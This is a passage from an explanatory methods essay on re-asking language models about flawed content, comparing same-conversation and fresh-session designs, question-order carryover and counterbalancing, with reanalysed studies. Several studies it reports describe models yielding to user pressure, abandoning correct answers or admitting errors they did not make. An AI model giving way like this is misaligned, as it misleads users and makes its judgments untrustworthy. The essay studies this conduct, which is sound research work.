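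The measures don't support that reading. The researchers told the system that its message could enable coercion and that the behaviour might be illegal, then instructed it to respond "by recognizing the harm". The 100% rate therefore shows little about what the system would have concluded without that instruction. The researchers also didn't send the same criticism after harmless messages. If the systems had apologised for those too, their acknowledgements would not be evidence that they recognised harm.

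The new sessions repeated the framed request for an abusive message. A fresh-context re-ask would instead have shown a system its earlier message and asked neutrally whether it was harmful. The return to the old behaviour was expected, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, because criticism in one conversation doesn't alter the model that answers in the next. But the high repeat rates show that most of the original failures weren't flukes.

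The systems refused 1,918 of 1,920 requests when told in a preamble that such output would be treated as harmful under a European directive. But the preamble and the later criticism both included a judgment of the output, so neither shows how the systems would have answered an open question.

### How much does the wording give away?

A re-ask can give away where the problem is, that the user thinks there is one, or what the right answer would be. Common wordings differ in how much of this they reveal:

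| Question after the summary | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| "Are the figures in this report correct?" | The part of the report to look at |
| "Please check the figures." | The part to look at, and that it is worth the effort of checking |
| "Is there an error in the figures?" | The part to look at, and that an error is a real possibility |
| "Are you sure?" | Doubt about the model's reply, but not about any part of it |
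| "Shouldn't the total be 85 million?" | The error and its correction |

This ordering is partly a judgment, since the experiments on pressure didn't compare the first three questions. An advantage of "Please check the figures" is that the investigator can inspect the work it requests. It also doesn't state that the earlier reply was wrong, though a user satisfied with the summary would have less reason to send it.

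Asking recent models "Are you sure?" changes their answers less often than its reputation suggests. On the moral questions in SycoLens, "Are you sure?" and two insults each raised the rate of changed answers an average of 2 or 3 points above the control. Stronger objections raised it by 8 or 9 points, and contrary opinions by 12 or 13. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models, but that experiment had no control without the challenge, so any second question might have produced some of those changes.

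The average hides large differences between models. GPT-5 mini moved 38.1 points when a user stated a contrary opinion and 4.7 points when a user said the answer didn't seem right. Haiku 4.5 moved 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. A model that resists one kind of pressure may therefore give way to another, and a study that uses only one wording can't show which model is more easily swayed.

"Are you sure?" also makes the two designs harder to compare. It refers to the model's previous reply, and a new session has none. An investigator who uses it in the conversation has to ask a different question in the new session, so any difference in the answers could come from the change of question.

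Tone can matter even if the information stays the same. Kim and Khashabi also tried three follow-ups that each named the rival answer and gave no reasons:

| Follow-up | Adopted the rival answer when the first was right | Adopted it when the first was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A formal request to assess the rival answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

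With the bluntest version, the models corrected nearly all their wrong answers but also abandoned three-quarters of their right ones. An investigator who wrote "The total should be 85 million" would probably get most of these models to admit an error, but the admission would be almost no evidence that the original answer was wrong. The formal version also included a reminder to consider the earlier analysis, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

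The result also depends on whether "yes" or "no" signals an error. Huang and Zhang found that pressure often shifts models toward answering "no", whichever way the question is worded. A model that leans toward "no" will appear to find more errors when asked "Are the figures correct?" and fewer when asked "Is there an error?" Across the arithmetic problems, the shift under a fairly confident opinion was 13.5 points over the two forms of the question combined, so a study that used only one form would be off by about half of that. Using each form for half of the reports mostly removes the problem.

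Details that seem unrelated to pressure can also change how often a model gives way. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also changed, so its position may not be the only cause.

Repeating the question can lower accuracy further. Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025), in *TRUTH DECAY*, challenged small models from 2024 up to seven times in a row. With "Are you sure?" challenges, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 31.8% after one challenge to 4.2% after seven. The questions had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Claude Haiku changed its wrong answers far more often than its right ones, but with ten options, many of those changes could have been to another wrong answer.

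### When the two pulls cancel

If *c* is the share of flags that consistency pressure removes in the same conversation and *p* is the share that the pressure of being asked again adds, then

A − R = *p* − *c*.

Equal rates in the two designs mean only that *p* and *c* are about the same size.

Suppose a model flags 70 of 100 flawed reports in new sessions. When asked in the original conversations, it stands by its summary in 20 of those 70 cases and no longer flags the error. But it also reports an error in 20 of the other 30, because the question sounds like a complaint. The conversation has changed the answer for 40 reports, yet the total is still 70. Asking the same question about matching reports without flaws would reveal whether the model reports errors just because of how the question sounds.

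Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern in SycoLens. On moral questions where a model's verdict varied, they compared a verdict the model itself occasionally gave with a bare planted verdict on the same side. In the control, the models abandoned the planted verdict about 9 points more often than their own. When a user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, the models abandoned both verdicts equally often. Measuring only the replies under pressure would have missed the difference.

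One unchanged answer reveals even less than an unchanged average, because a model that is close to changing its answer may still give the same one. If a model gives way in 20% of its replies to a question, its most likely reply is still to hold firm, and a researcher who collects only that reply will record no effect. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues collected 20 replies to every prompt. Kim and Khashabi collected only the most likely reply, so their method would have missed any tendency to give way that was too weak to change that reply.

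## Does it matter whether the framed or the neutral version comes first?

The order matters a great deal if both versions share a conversation, and not at all if each has its own session. Researchers who study people often handle order effects by running half of their tests in each order. But this cancels the effect only if the first version influences the second answer equally in both orders, which is unlikely when a model is asked about errors.

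In the annual report example, the request for a summary comes first. An investigator could instead ask whether the figures are correct before requesting the summary. A model that has just said the total should be 85 million is unlikely to write a summary that gives 95 million without comment. In either order, pressure to be consistent makes the second answer more like the first, so the difference between the two versions looks smaller than it is.

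### An invented example

Suppose an investigator gives a model a set of flawed reports and records how often the model flags the error. The rates in this table are invented.

| Design | Framed version | Neutral version | Neutral minus framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version in a new session | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One conversation, framed first | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| One conversation, neutral first | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

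The true effect of the framing, measured in new sessions, is 0.50. When the framed version comes first, the model lets 70 of 100 errors pass and then flags only 25 of those 70 when asked the neutral question, so the effect appears to be 0.25, half its true size. When the neutral version comes first, the model flags 80 errors and still mentions 70 of them in its summaries, so the effect appears to be only 0.10. The average of the two orders is 0.175, about a third of the true effect.

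Comparing only the second answers would be even worse. The model flags 70% of errors in the framed version and 55% in the neutral one, so asking for a summary would seem to make it more likely to mention errors.

The summaries that come second are also hard to score. A model that has already reported the mistake may write 85 million in its summary without explaining the change, or leave out the warning because the user has already read it. These summaries don't flag the error, but they aren't cases of suppressed detection, and counting them as such would measure whether the model repeats itself.

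### When does averaging the two orders work?

Running half of the tests in each order is called counterbalancing. To see when it works, let *F* and *N* be the flag rates for the framed and neutral versions in new sessions, so that the framing effect is *E* = *N* − *F*. Let *x* be the carryover onto the neutral version when it comes second, and *y* the carryover onto the framed version when that comes second. The two orders then give

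framed first: (*N* + *x*) − *F* = *E* + *x*

neutral first: *N* − (*F* + *y*) = *E* − *y*

average: *E* + (*x* − *y*) ÷ 2

The average is off by half the difference between the two carryovers. In the example, *x* = 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25 and *y* = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so the bias is (−0.25 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = −0.325. Adding this to the true effect of 0.50 gives the misleading average of 0.175.

Counterbalancing therefore removes the bias only if *x* and *y* are equal. Suppose that being asked a second time raises the model's flag rate by 0.10, whichever version comes second. The two orders would give effects of 0.60 and 0.40, and their average would equal the true effect of 0.50.

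Consistency pressure, by contrast, shrinks the measured framing effect whichever version comes first. The model mostly doesn't flag the error in the framed version and mostly does in the neutral one, so the pressure lowers the neutral rate when the framed version comes first and raises the framed rate when the neutral version does. These carryovers have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other adds their sizes. If the model always repeated its first answer, both orders would show no framing effect, however large the real one was.

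If consistency pressure were the only carryover, the average would be a safe lower limit, because the pressure can shrink the effect to zero but can't reverse it. But a neutral question can also sound like a complaint when it follows a summary, which would raise *x*. A request for a summary doesn't sound like a complaint when it follows a question about the figures, so *y* would not change. If the increase in *x* outweighed the consistency pressure, the average would be too high. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

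Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove the same result for survey experiments in which each respondent answers under both conditions. They call the difference between the two average carryovers the gap, and show that the pooled estimate (the average of the two orders) equals the true effect plus half the gap. The pooled estimate is therefore correct even when carryover is large, as long as the average carryover is the same in both orders. The proof allows both the effect and the carryover to vary between respondents.

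They nevertheless recommend the design for surveys because it makes estimates more precise. In one experiment they reanalyse, 453 people gave their views on government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. Using both answers instead of only the first cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033 on a three-point scale. Across the eight papers they could check, the estimated gap averaged 35% of the pooled estimate, well below the level of about 117% at which a significant result would typically have lost significance.

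That reassurance doesn't apply to the invented example, where the gap is 0.65, 3.7 times the pooled estimate. The pooled estimate still has the right sign, because this gap shrinks the effect, but its size is badly wrong. Real carryovers may be smaller than the invented ones, but an investigator would have to measure them to find out, and that requires answers from new sessions anyway.

### Why not test for carryover first?

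According to Liu and Zhang, Freeman showed in 1989 that when a study runs both orders, it is unsafe to let a test for unequal carryovers decide how the results are analyzed. In this two-step method, which medical statisticians have long known, the investigator pools the results if the test finds no difference between the carryovers and uses only the first answers if it does. Freeman found that the method's 95% confidence intervals contain the true effect in fewer than 95% of studies even when the carryovers are equal, and in considerably fewer when they aren't. He concluded that the method was too misleading for practical use.

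The method fails partly because the test often misses a real difference. To show this, Liu and Zhang took the data on welfare spending and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers in one of the two orders. The test still found no significant difference, so an analyst following the two-step method would have pooled the altered data.

The other problem arises even when there is no difference. The investigator uses the data to choose between two estimates, then reports the chosen estimate's ordinary confidence interval, which doesn't account for that choice. In calculations based on the same survey, the intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when the difference was zero and as little as 43.3% when it was 0.19 points.

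A larger study doesn't usefully fix the method. If the gap stays the same, the intervals at first get worse as the sample grows, because they narrow around the wrong value. They recover only once the test detects the gap nearly every time, and by then the investigator is using only the first answers.

Liu and Zhang also show that the test for carryover is weaker than a simple test of the effect on first answers, as long as the gap is no larger than the effect. They think this condition is reasonable for surveys, where the first question's influence has usually faded by the second answer. In the invented example, the gap (0.65) is larger than the effect (0.50), but the carryover test is still weaker because it combines four noisy rates instead of two.

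Suppose the investigator uses 20 reports in each order, and the model flags an error in the framed version only if it also flags it in the neutral one. By the usual approximation, she would detect the framing effect about 96% of the time with a test on the first answers, but she would detect the gap only about 70% of the time with the carryover test. In the other 30% of studies, she would miss the gap, pool the orders, and report an effect near 0.175.

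### How much does question order move real models?

Models can be more sensitive to question order than people are. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after being told that one of them had recently performed surgery. It also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, either before or after the puzzle.

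When that question came first, Claude answered in all 210 conversations that the person who had performed surgery was certainly the doctor. When it came last, Claude's median estimate was 95%. On a scale from 0 (order made no difference) to 1 (every answer in one order was higher than every answer in the other), the effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for people.

The earlier question made Claude's answer more coherent. The models almost always said that nurses never perform surgery, which would mean that the doctor performed it. Similarly, a question about the half-year figures could make the model use them properly in a later summary. Carryover onto the framed version may therefore include some help with the task as well as pressure to be consistent. Both models are old, and newer ones may respond to order differently.

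Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested whether language models show a pattern found in human surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, half of the respondents were asked whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and the other half were asked in the reverse order. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% when first and 60% when second. But the share of people who answered differently for the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

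The quantum question equality, or QQ equality, is the prediction that these two shares match:

P(answers differ, A asked first) = P(answers differ, B asked first)

The equality comes from a model of judgment that uses mathematics from quantum physics, and it holds closely across 72 datasets from people. It allows the answers to each question to shift with order, as they did in the poll, and restricts only how often the two answers disagree.

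Kang proves that plain repetition also satisfies the equality, so a pass doesn't show that the order of two questions is harmless. Suppose that a model repeats its first answer half of the time and otherwise answers afresh, and that its flag rates in new sessions are again 0.30 and 0.80. Its two answers will disagree 31% of the time in either order, which satisfies the equality exactly, but the measured framing effect will be 0.25 instead of 0.50 in both orders. The equality can't detect consistency pressure that is equally strong in both orders.

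Kang then ran the test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old opinion polls. For each pair, Kang measured the probability of each answer to the first question, wrote each answer into the assistant turn in a separate copy of the conversation, and asked the second question in both copies. Weighting the copies by the probability of the first answer gives the probability of every combination of answers, including those that start with an answer the model would rarely give by itself. Kang repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

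Order mattered a lot. In 12 of the 18 pairs, the answers to at least one question shifted by more than 30 percentage points depending on whether that question came first or second. Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality.

We can learn little from those verdicts about how the model answers, because its replies were almost all-or-nothing. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where Kang measured it. When answers are this lopsided, a single reversal can decide whether the equality holds. One pair passed even though the order substantially changed the model's answers. In one order, the model said yes to both questions 39% of the time and no to both the rest of the time. In the other, it always said no to both. The equality held because the two answers always matched in both orders.

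The answer labels also affected some verdicts. For 13 of the pairs, the model replied with "A" or "B", and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the labels the second time. The swap reversed the verdict for four of them. An investigator who asks a model to reply "A" for "correct" and "B" for "contains an error" should therefore swap the labels in half of her tests. Otherwise, a bias toward one letter could look like an effect of order.

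### Many reports in one conversation

The order of the reports can matter as well as the order of the questions. Developers sometimes save money by having a model judge many items in one conversation, so each verdict follows all the earlier ones. In *AMEL*, short for "accumulated message effects on language model judgments", Temkit (2026) tested whether the earlier verdicts affect the later ones. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy, both with no history and after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. In the main conditions, either 90% of the earlier answers were "yes" or 90% were "no".

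The model's most common verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, since each verdict came from only ten replies. With no history, though, the models gave the same reply about 97% of the time. Items a model was already unsure about moved about twice as much as the others. Fifty earlier judgments had no more effect than five, but Temkit didn't test fewer than five, so the experiment doesn't show what a single earlier answer would do.

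The study is good evidence that earlier judgments can change later ones, but weak evidence about the direction of the change. Temkit describes a shift of about five percentage points toward "no". However, the scoring formula gives a negative score when a model moves away from the most common answer in its history, and the average score after histories of mostly "no" was negative. By that formula, the models said "no" less often after seeing themselves say it repeatedly. A separate measurement of GPT-4.1 Nano on code review also found that "yes" became more likely after both kinds of history.

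Temkit also had three small models work through all 21 items on a topic in one conversation, so the history consisted of their own answers. In the fixed order, seven clearly good items came first, then seven borderline, then seven clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the last group and stayed there. The main text attributes this drift to the model's growing history of its own answers.

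Much of the rise comes from correct answers. A perfect judge would say "yes" to every good item and "no" to every bad one, so its rate of "no" would also climb from 0% to 100%. According to an appendix to the paper, the design can't separate correct answering from drift. In the other arrangement, items likely to get "yes" alternated with items likely to get "no", and the rate didn't climb. This isn't evidence that alternating the items prevents drift, because a perfect judge's rate wouldn't have climbed there either.

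Comparing each item with the same item judged in a new session is more informative, and it gives the opposite result. The average shift was 0.015 in the fixed order and 0.116 in the alternating order, and only the first could be chance. Shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the fixed order, so it isn't necessarily safer. Still, these figures don't support Temkit's advice to alternate the items when new sessions are too expensive. The paper's first recommendation, to use a new session for every item, has much better support.

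Always asking the framed version first creates the same problem as Temkit's fixed order. Every neutral answer is also a second answer, so the data can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of the position.

### A new session for each version

Waiting for carryover to wear off doesn't always work with people. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that it often isn't feasible in studies of programmers, who would have to unlearn a technique they had just practised. They reviewed 67 experiments in which each participant worked under every condition, and only about 3% included carryover in the statistical analysis. All of these experiments came from papers that cite a guide on how to include it, and the figure for the whole field is therefore probably no higher.

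A new session avoids this problem and keeps the main benefit of testing the same participant twice. In studies of people, comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences between people. In a study of flawed content, the differences to remove are those between reports, since some errors are much easier to find than others. The investigator can give the model each report twice, once in each version, and compare the two answers for each report.

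With the invented rates and 100 reports, this pairing gives a standard error of 0.05 for the framing effect, again assuming that the model flags an error in the framed version only if it also flags it in the neutral one. Using a separate set of 100 reports for each version would raise the standard error to 0.061, and it wouldn't show which errors the framing causes the model to miss, as the pairing does.

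Using new sessions adds a modest cost. Asking twice takes two calls to the model whether in separate sessions or in one conversation, but Temkit notes that developers who use new sessions lose the savings from prompt caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed.

An investigator who has already run the framed and neutral versions in shared conversations, in both orders, may not need to start again. The first answer in each conversation is a new-session answer because nothing comes before it. If she ran each report in both orders, the first answers give her the paired comparison she needs. If she ran each report in only one order, she can still compare the first answers, but with less precision. She should leave the second answers out of the estimate of the framing effect, whatever the result of a test for carryover.

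### When order is the thing to study

Sometimes an investigator wants to measure how an earlier exchange affects a later answer, and new sessions would remove that effect. A developer who wants the admission rate has to put the framed version first, as the user does. The relevant figure in the example is 0.55.

Someone designing a workflow may want to know whether asking the model to check the figures before it writes a summary protects the summary's readers. To find out, she can put the neutral version first and compare the proportion of errors the model then mentions (0.70) with the proportion it mentions when nobody has asked for a check (0.30). The increase of 0.40 would be a bias in an estimate of the framing effect, but here it is the benefit of checking first. She should also count summaries that silently use the right total, since they also spare readers the mistake.

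The question of order also arises when a company has a model review a long queue of documents in one conversation and wants to know whether it treats the fortieth the same as the first. To test this, the company has to put the same document at different places in the queue, so that its position changes while its difficulty stays the same.

In all these cases she should report each order separately, next to the rates from new sessions. The average of 0.175 is the rate for a user who is equally likely to ask for the summary first or the check first, and it can't be used to answer any of these questions.

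## What happens when the two designs are run side by side?

A new session does clearly better than the same conversation in some comparisons and no better in others. It helps most when the earlier messages have steered the model away from a correct answer it could otherwise give, and hardly at all when the model could not answer correctly even without them. Few researchers have run both designs on the same content, and one has since withdrawn the main claim of their test, which was among the most direct.

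### Reviewing a document in the session that produced it

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. For example, one program counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic created.

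The same model reviewed each item under four conditions: in the session that had produced it, again in that session with the first review visible, in a new session given the item and the original request, and in a new session given only the item. Song ran each condition three times, for a total of 360 reviews.

A program then compared the problems that each review reported with the planted errors. The overall score, F1, combines precision and recall:

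F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a review reports four problems and two of them are planted errors, its precision is 50%. Its recall is 40%, because it found two of the five planted errors. Its F1 is about 44%. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't score well by reporting everything it can think of or by reporting only one safe finding.

These are the averages after Song revised the paper:

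| Where the model reviewed the item | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original session, once | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Original session, second time | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New session, item alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

All four scores are low, partly because the scoring program counted a real flaw as a false finding if nobody had planted it. The program could also raise a score by crediting a review that named the right line of a document but described the wrong problem there. Song didn't check the matches by hand.

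### The claim that Song withdrew

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the new session scored 28.6%, compared with 24.6% for a single review in the original session. The p-value was 0.008, meaning that if the two conditions were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the test used only the first of the three runs, which was by far the new session's best. Its reviews matched 56 of the 150 planted errors in that run, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two.

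Song later audited the records and excluded the third run in the original session. The script that wrote the results files already contained 92% of the run's findings word for word, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. Excluding the run raised the average F1 from 24.6% to 27.1%, which implies that the run scored about 19.6%. The remaining gap is 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.26, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

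The original session found slightly more of the errors than the new session (28.3% against 27.1% recall). The new session had a slightly higher F1, but only because it reported fewer false findings, so recall is the better guide to how many errors each design brings out. Neither difference means much, because three runs of the same condition found between 19% and 37% of the errors.

A review in a new session still scores higher than a second review in the original session, 28.6% to 21.7% (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a new session. However, the model in the new session was reviewing the item for the first time, while the model in the original session had already reviewed it once and could see that review. The comparison therefore changes the number of reviews as well as the session, and asking twice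 may be what lowered the score.

### What else changed with the session

The new session that received only the item also lacked the original request, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* noted this in its October 2026 reanalysis of the data.

The new session that kept the request comes closest to separating the effect of removing the conversation from that of removing the request. Its F1 was 23.8%, lower than the 27.1% for a single review in the original session, so removing the conversation while keeping the request brought no benefit. Removing the request as well raised the score to 28.6%, perhaps because the reviewer then judges the item itself instead of checking it against instructions. But that increase is not statistically significant either (p = 0.057 after correction), and reviewers from other companies did not show a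 consistent benefit. Without the request, F1 changed by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last figure drops to +0.9 if failed calls count as reviews that found nothing.

Song reports that the reviews also differed in language, with the model writing in Korean in the original session and in English in the new ones. Claude may review better in English, which would favour the new sessions. The scoring program may have favoured the original session, since it looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors. Song argues that language can't explain everything, because the new session with the request also used English and scored poorly. The reanalysis undermines this argument, because it found that only 20 of the 30 reviews of the item alone were in English in the first run, while the reviews in the other conditions were mostly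 in Korean.

A more basic problem is that nobody can now check how much of the original conversation the reviewers in the original session saw. Song ran all the reviews through a tool that starts each one as an independent session, and kept no record of the prompts that the original-session reviewers received.

### Do the two designs find different errors?

Two designs could find the same number of errors without finding the same errors. The reanalysis measured how far the two sets matched with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one of them found.

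| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude in new sessions | 52.2% |
| Two by Claude in the original session | 61.8% |
| One by Claude in each | 59.9% |
| Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude in a new session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

A review in the original conversation overlapped slightly more with a new-session review than two new-session reviews did with each other. The overlap should have been smaller if the original conversation had made Claude miss particular errors, so there is no sign that this happened. This is only rough evidence, because overlap also depends on how many errors each review finds.

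Changing the model made a larger difference. Two new-session reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. This may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 items with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

### More rounds, more false findings

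Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second round of review helps when every review is in a new session. The study used the same 30 items and the same model, but all the prompts were in Korean. In two conditions, the second reviewer saw questions from the first review, either alone or with answers from another session that played the author. In the third, the second reviewer saw only the item.

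| Reviews | Planted errors found (of 5) | False findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two, the second with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Two, the second with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Two, the second with the item alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

On average, a second round found less than half an additional error per item and added three to four and a half false findings. Part of the drop in F1 came from Song's scoring, which counted repeated reports of the same error against precision. With the repeats excluded, precision still fell from about a third to about a quarter.

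Song argues that pressure causes the extra false findings, because a reviewer who has to report something new after the easy errors are gone will invent it. The results don't fit this explanation well. The condition with the most false findings was the one in which the reviewer saw only the item and couldn't have known about a first round. If one review contains about five false findings, two independent reviews combined will contain nearly ten. The reviewers who knew about the earlier round added fewer.

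In a pilot, some reviewers who saw the questions and answers made a different kind of mistake and began to criticise the answers instead of the document. In one case, three of the four new findings were about the author's replies. Re-asking in the same conversation carries the same risk, because a model asked about a report may comment on the earlier discussion instead.

Voting worked much better than combining the lists. When Song kept only the findings that at least two of three separate reviews agreed on, F1 was 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for a single review. An investigator who re-asks several times and counts an error as recognised if any answer mentions it will find more real errors but also get more false alarms.

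These F1 scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A single review of the item alone scored 28.6% in the first study and 37.6% in the second, mainly because Song had improved how the scoring program handled Korean grammar. The nine-point difference is six times the gap between the original session and a new one in the first study. The second study also had no same-session condition, and it cites an advantage over a single same-session review, a claim Song has since withdrawn.

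All three of Song's papers rely on the same 30 items. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the items, planted the errors in them and produced all the same-model reviews. None of the papers has been peer reviewed.

### Wrong answers that stayed wrong

Short factual questions are easier to score than documents. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions, and it got 81 wrong. The user then told it to answer again, but not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. All 81 answers stayed wrong. Tran tried several ways of correcting them:

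| Next step | Answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Asking again until turn 3 | 1 |
| Asking again until turn 5 | 2 |
| Asking again until turn 10 | 3 |
| Asking the original question in a new chat | 0 |
| Supplying the right answer | 75% to 95%, depending on the wording |

Tran then repeated the test on larger question sets and other models, with the plan fixed in advance. Across Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, starting a new chat corrected at most about 5% of the persistent errors.

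The zero is less informative than it looks because Tran had the model choose its most likely next word at every step. The same question in an empty chat should therefore produce much the same answer as before, whatever else the model knows. With some randomness, the model might have corrected a few of its less certain answers in a new chat.

The new chat also repeated the original question. A fresh-context re-ask would have shown the model its wrong answer and asked whether it was correct, which is an easier task. Someone who can't remember who painted a picture may still know that it wasn't Picasso. Qwen2.5-7B could often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When Tran had it judge whether its first answers were true, and compared pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it had given the right one a higher probability of "true" in about 85% of pairs. When it could abstain, it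 did so for 94% of the persistent errors, but also for 62% of the answers it had got right. The model could therefore detect many of its errors to some degree, even though neither design led it to the right answer.

Accepting the right answer also doesn't show that the model already knew it. When the user stated the right answer without saying that the model was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57 of its 81 wrong answers. When the user stated a plausible wrong answer in the same way, it gave up 77 of its 119 right ones. It adopted the user's answer at nearly the same rate whether or not the answer was true.

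### Right answers that a user talked the model out of

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A user then insisted on the same wrong answer for up to four turns, for instance that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Belgrade, not Sarajevo. As soon as the model accepted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation. They then asked the original question again, either at the end of that conversation or in a new session. In both cases they told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any earlier claims.

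Five small open models accepted a wrong answer in 126 cases. They returned to the right answer in 68 of these cases when they could see the full conversation, and in 114 when asked in a new session. After adjusting for the model and the source of the question, Dutta and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.055 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.130) for the full conversation compared with a new session. The odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, were therefore about 18 times as high in a new session.

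That figure doesn't describe a typical model, because most of the difference comes from one of the five.

| Model | Right with the full conversation | Right in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 27 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 21 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 of 46 | 42 of 46 |

The difference remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons only for Llama 3.2 3B. Without that model, the totals are 61 and 72 of 80.

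Dutta and colleagues later ran a more tightly controlled version on three models and added two shorter histories. One replaced the argument with a neutral exchange, in which the user asked the question and the assistant replied only that it had noted it. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 42 of the 46 cases after this exchange, compared with 41 in a new session and 16 after the full conversation. Its accuracy was 56.5 percentage points lower after the full conversation than after the neutral exchange, with a confidence interval from 43.5 to 69.6. An earlier exchange did not in itself reduce accuracy, which agrees with the evidence that a conversation's contents matter more than a small increase in its length.

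The drop from the neutral exchange to the full conversation was much smaller for the other two models. It was 9.7 points for Qwen 3.5 4B (interval 0 to 22.6) and 8.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (interval −2.9 to 20.6), and neither drop was significant after correction.

The other shorter history contained only the question and the model's original right answer. Llama 3.2 3B scored 32 of 46 with this history, compared with 41 of 46 in a new session. The difference was 19.6 points, with an interval from 6.5 to 34.8, but it was not significant after the correction. Pressure to be consistent should have helped, because the earlier answer was right. The model may have taken the instruction to disregard earlier claims as applying to its own correct answer.

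Small technical details also affected these results. With the full conversation, Llama 3.2 3B got 7 of the 46 questions right in the original run and 16 in the controlled one, although the messages were meant to be the same. For the controlled run, the researchers had restored the original order of the fields in the required answer format and controlled the random seeds, but they can't tell which difference between the runs was responsible.

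Larger models did not benefit from a new session. Users talked six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, out of a total of 87 right answers. The models recovered 75 of these in a new session and 79 (91%) in the same conversation, which left little room for a new session to do better.

### Back to the starting point

The two studies of factual questions got different results because the researchers chose their questions differently. Tran kept questions that the model had got wrong at the start, and a new session corrected none of the errors. Dutta and colleagues kept questions that the model had answered correctly twice, and a new session corrected 90% of the errors. In both studies, the new session mostly returned the model to how it had performed before the conversation. A new session can therefore recover knowledge that the conversation has suppressed, but can't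 supply knowledge that the model lacks.

In the annual report example, a new session can help the model find the error because the model only needs to add 40 and 45, which current models can do. If the total were right but the company had overstated its first-half sales, nothing in the report would reveal the overstatement, so no number of new sessions would help.

A new session also discards anything true that the model learned during the conversation. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy of asking the question again in two new sessions whenever a model changed its answer. If the two answers agreed, the policy returned that answer, and otherwise it abstained. This reduced the cases in which a model held on to a false claim from 2 of 200 to none. But on a separate set of questions where the user had correctly pointed out an error, right answers fell from 163 of 200 to none, because the models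 had got the right answer from the user and could not produce it without the conversation.

Song's own paper shows the same limit. Before its release, Song had new sessions review the draft. One reported 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. Another found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Song discovered the unverifiable run only later, by auditing the underlying records, which a reviewer given only the text could not have seen.

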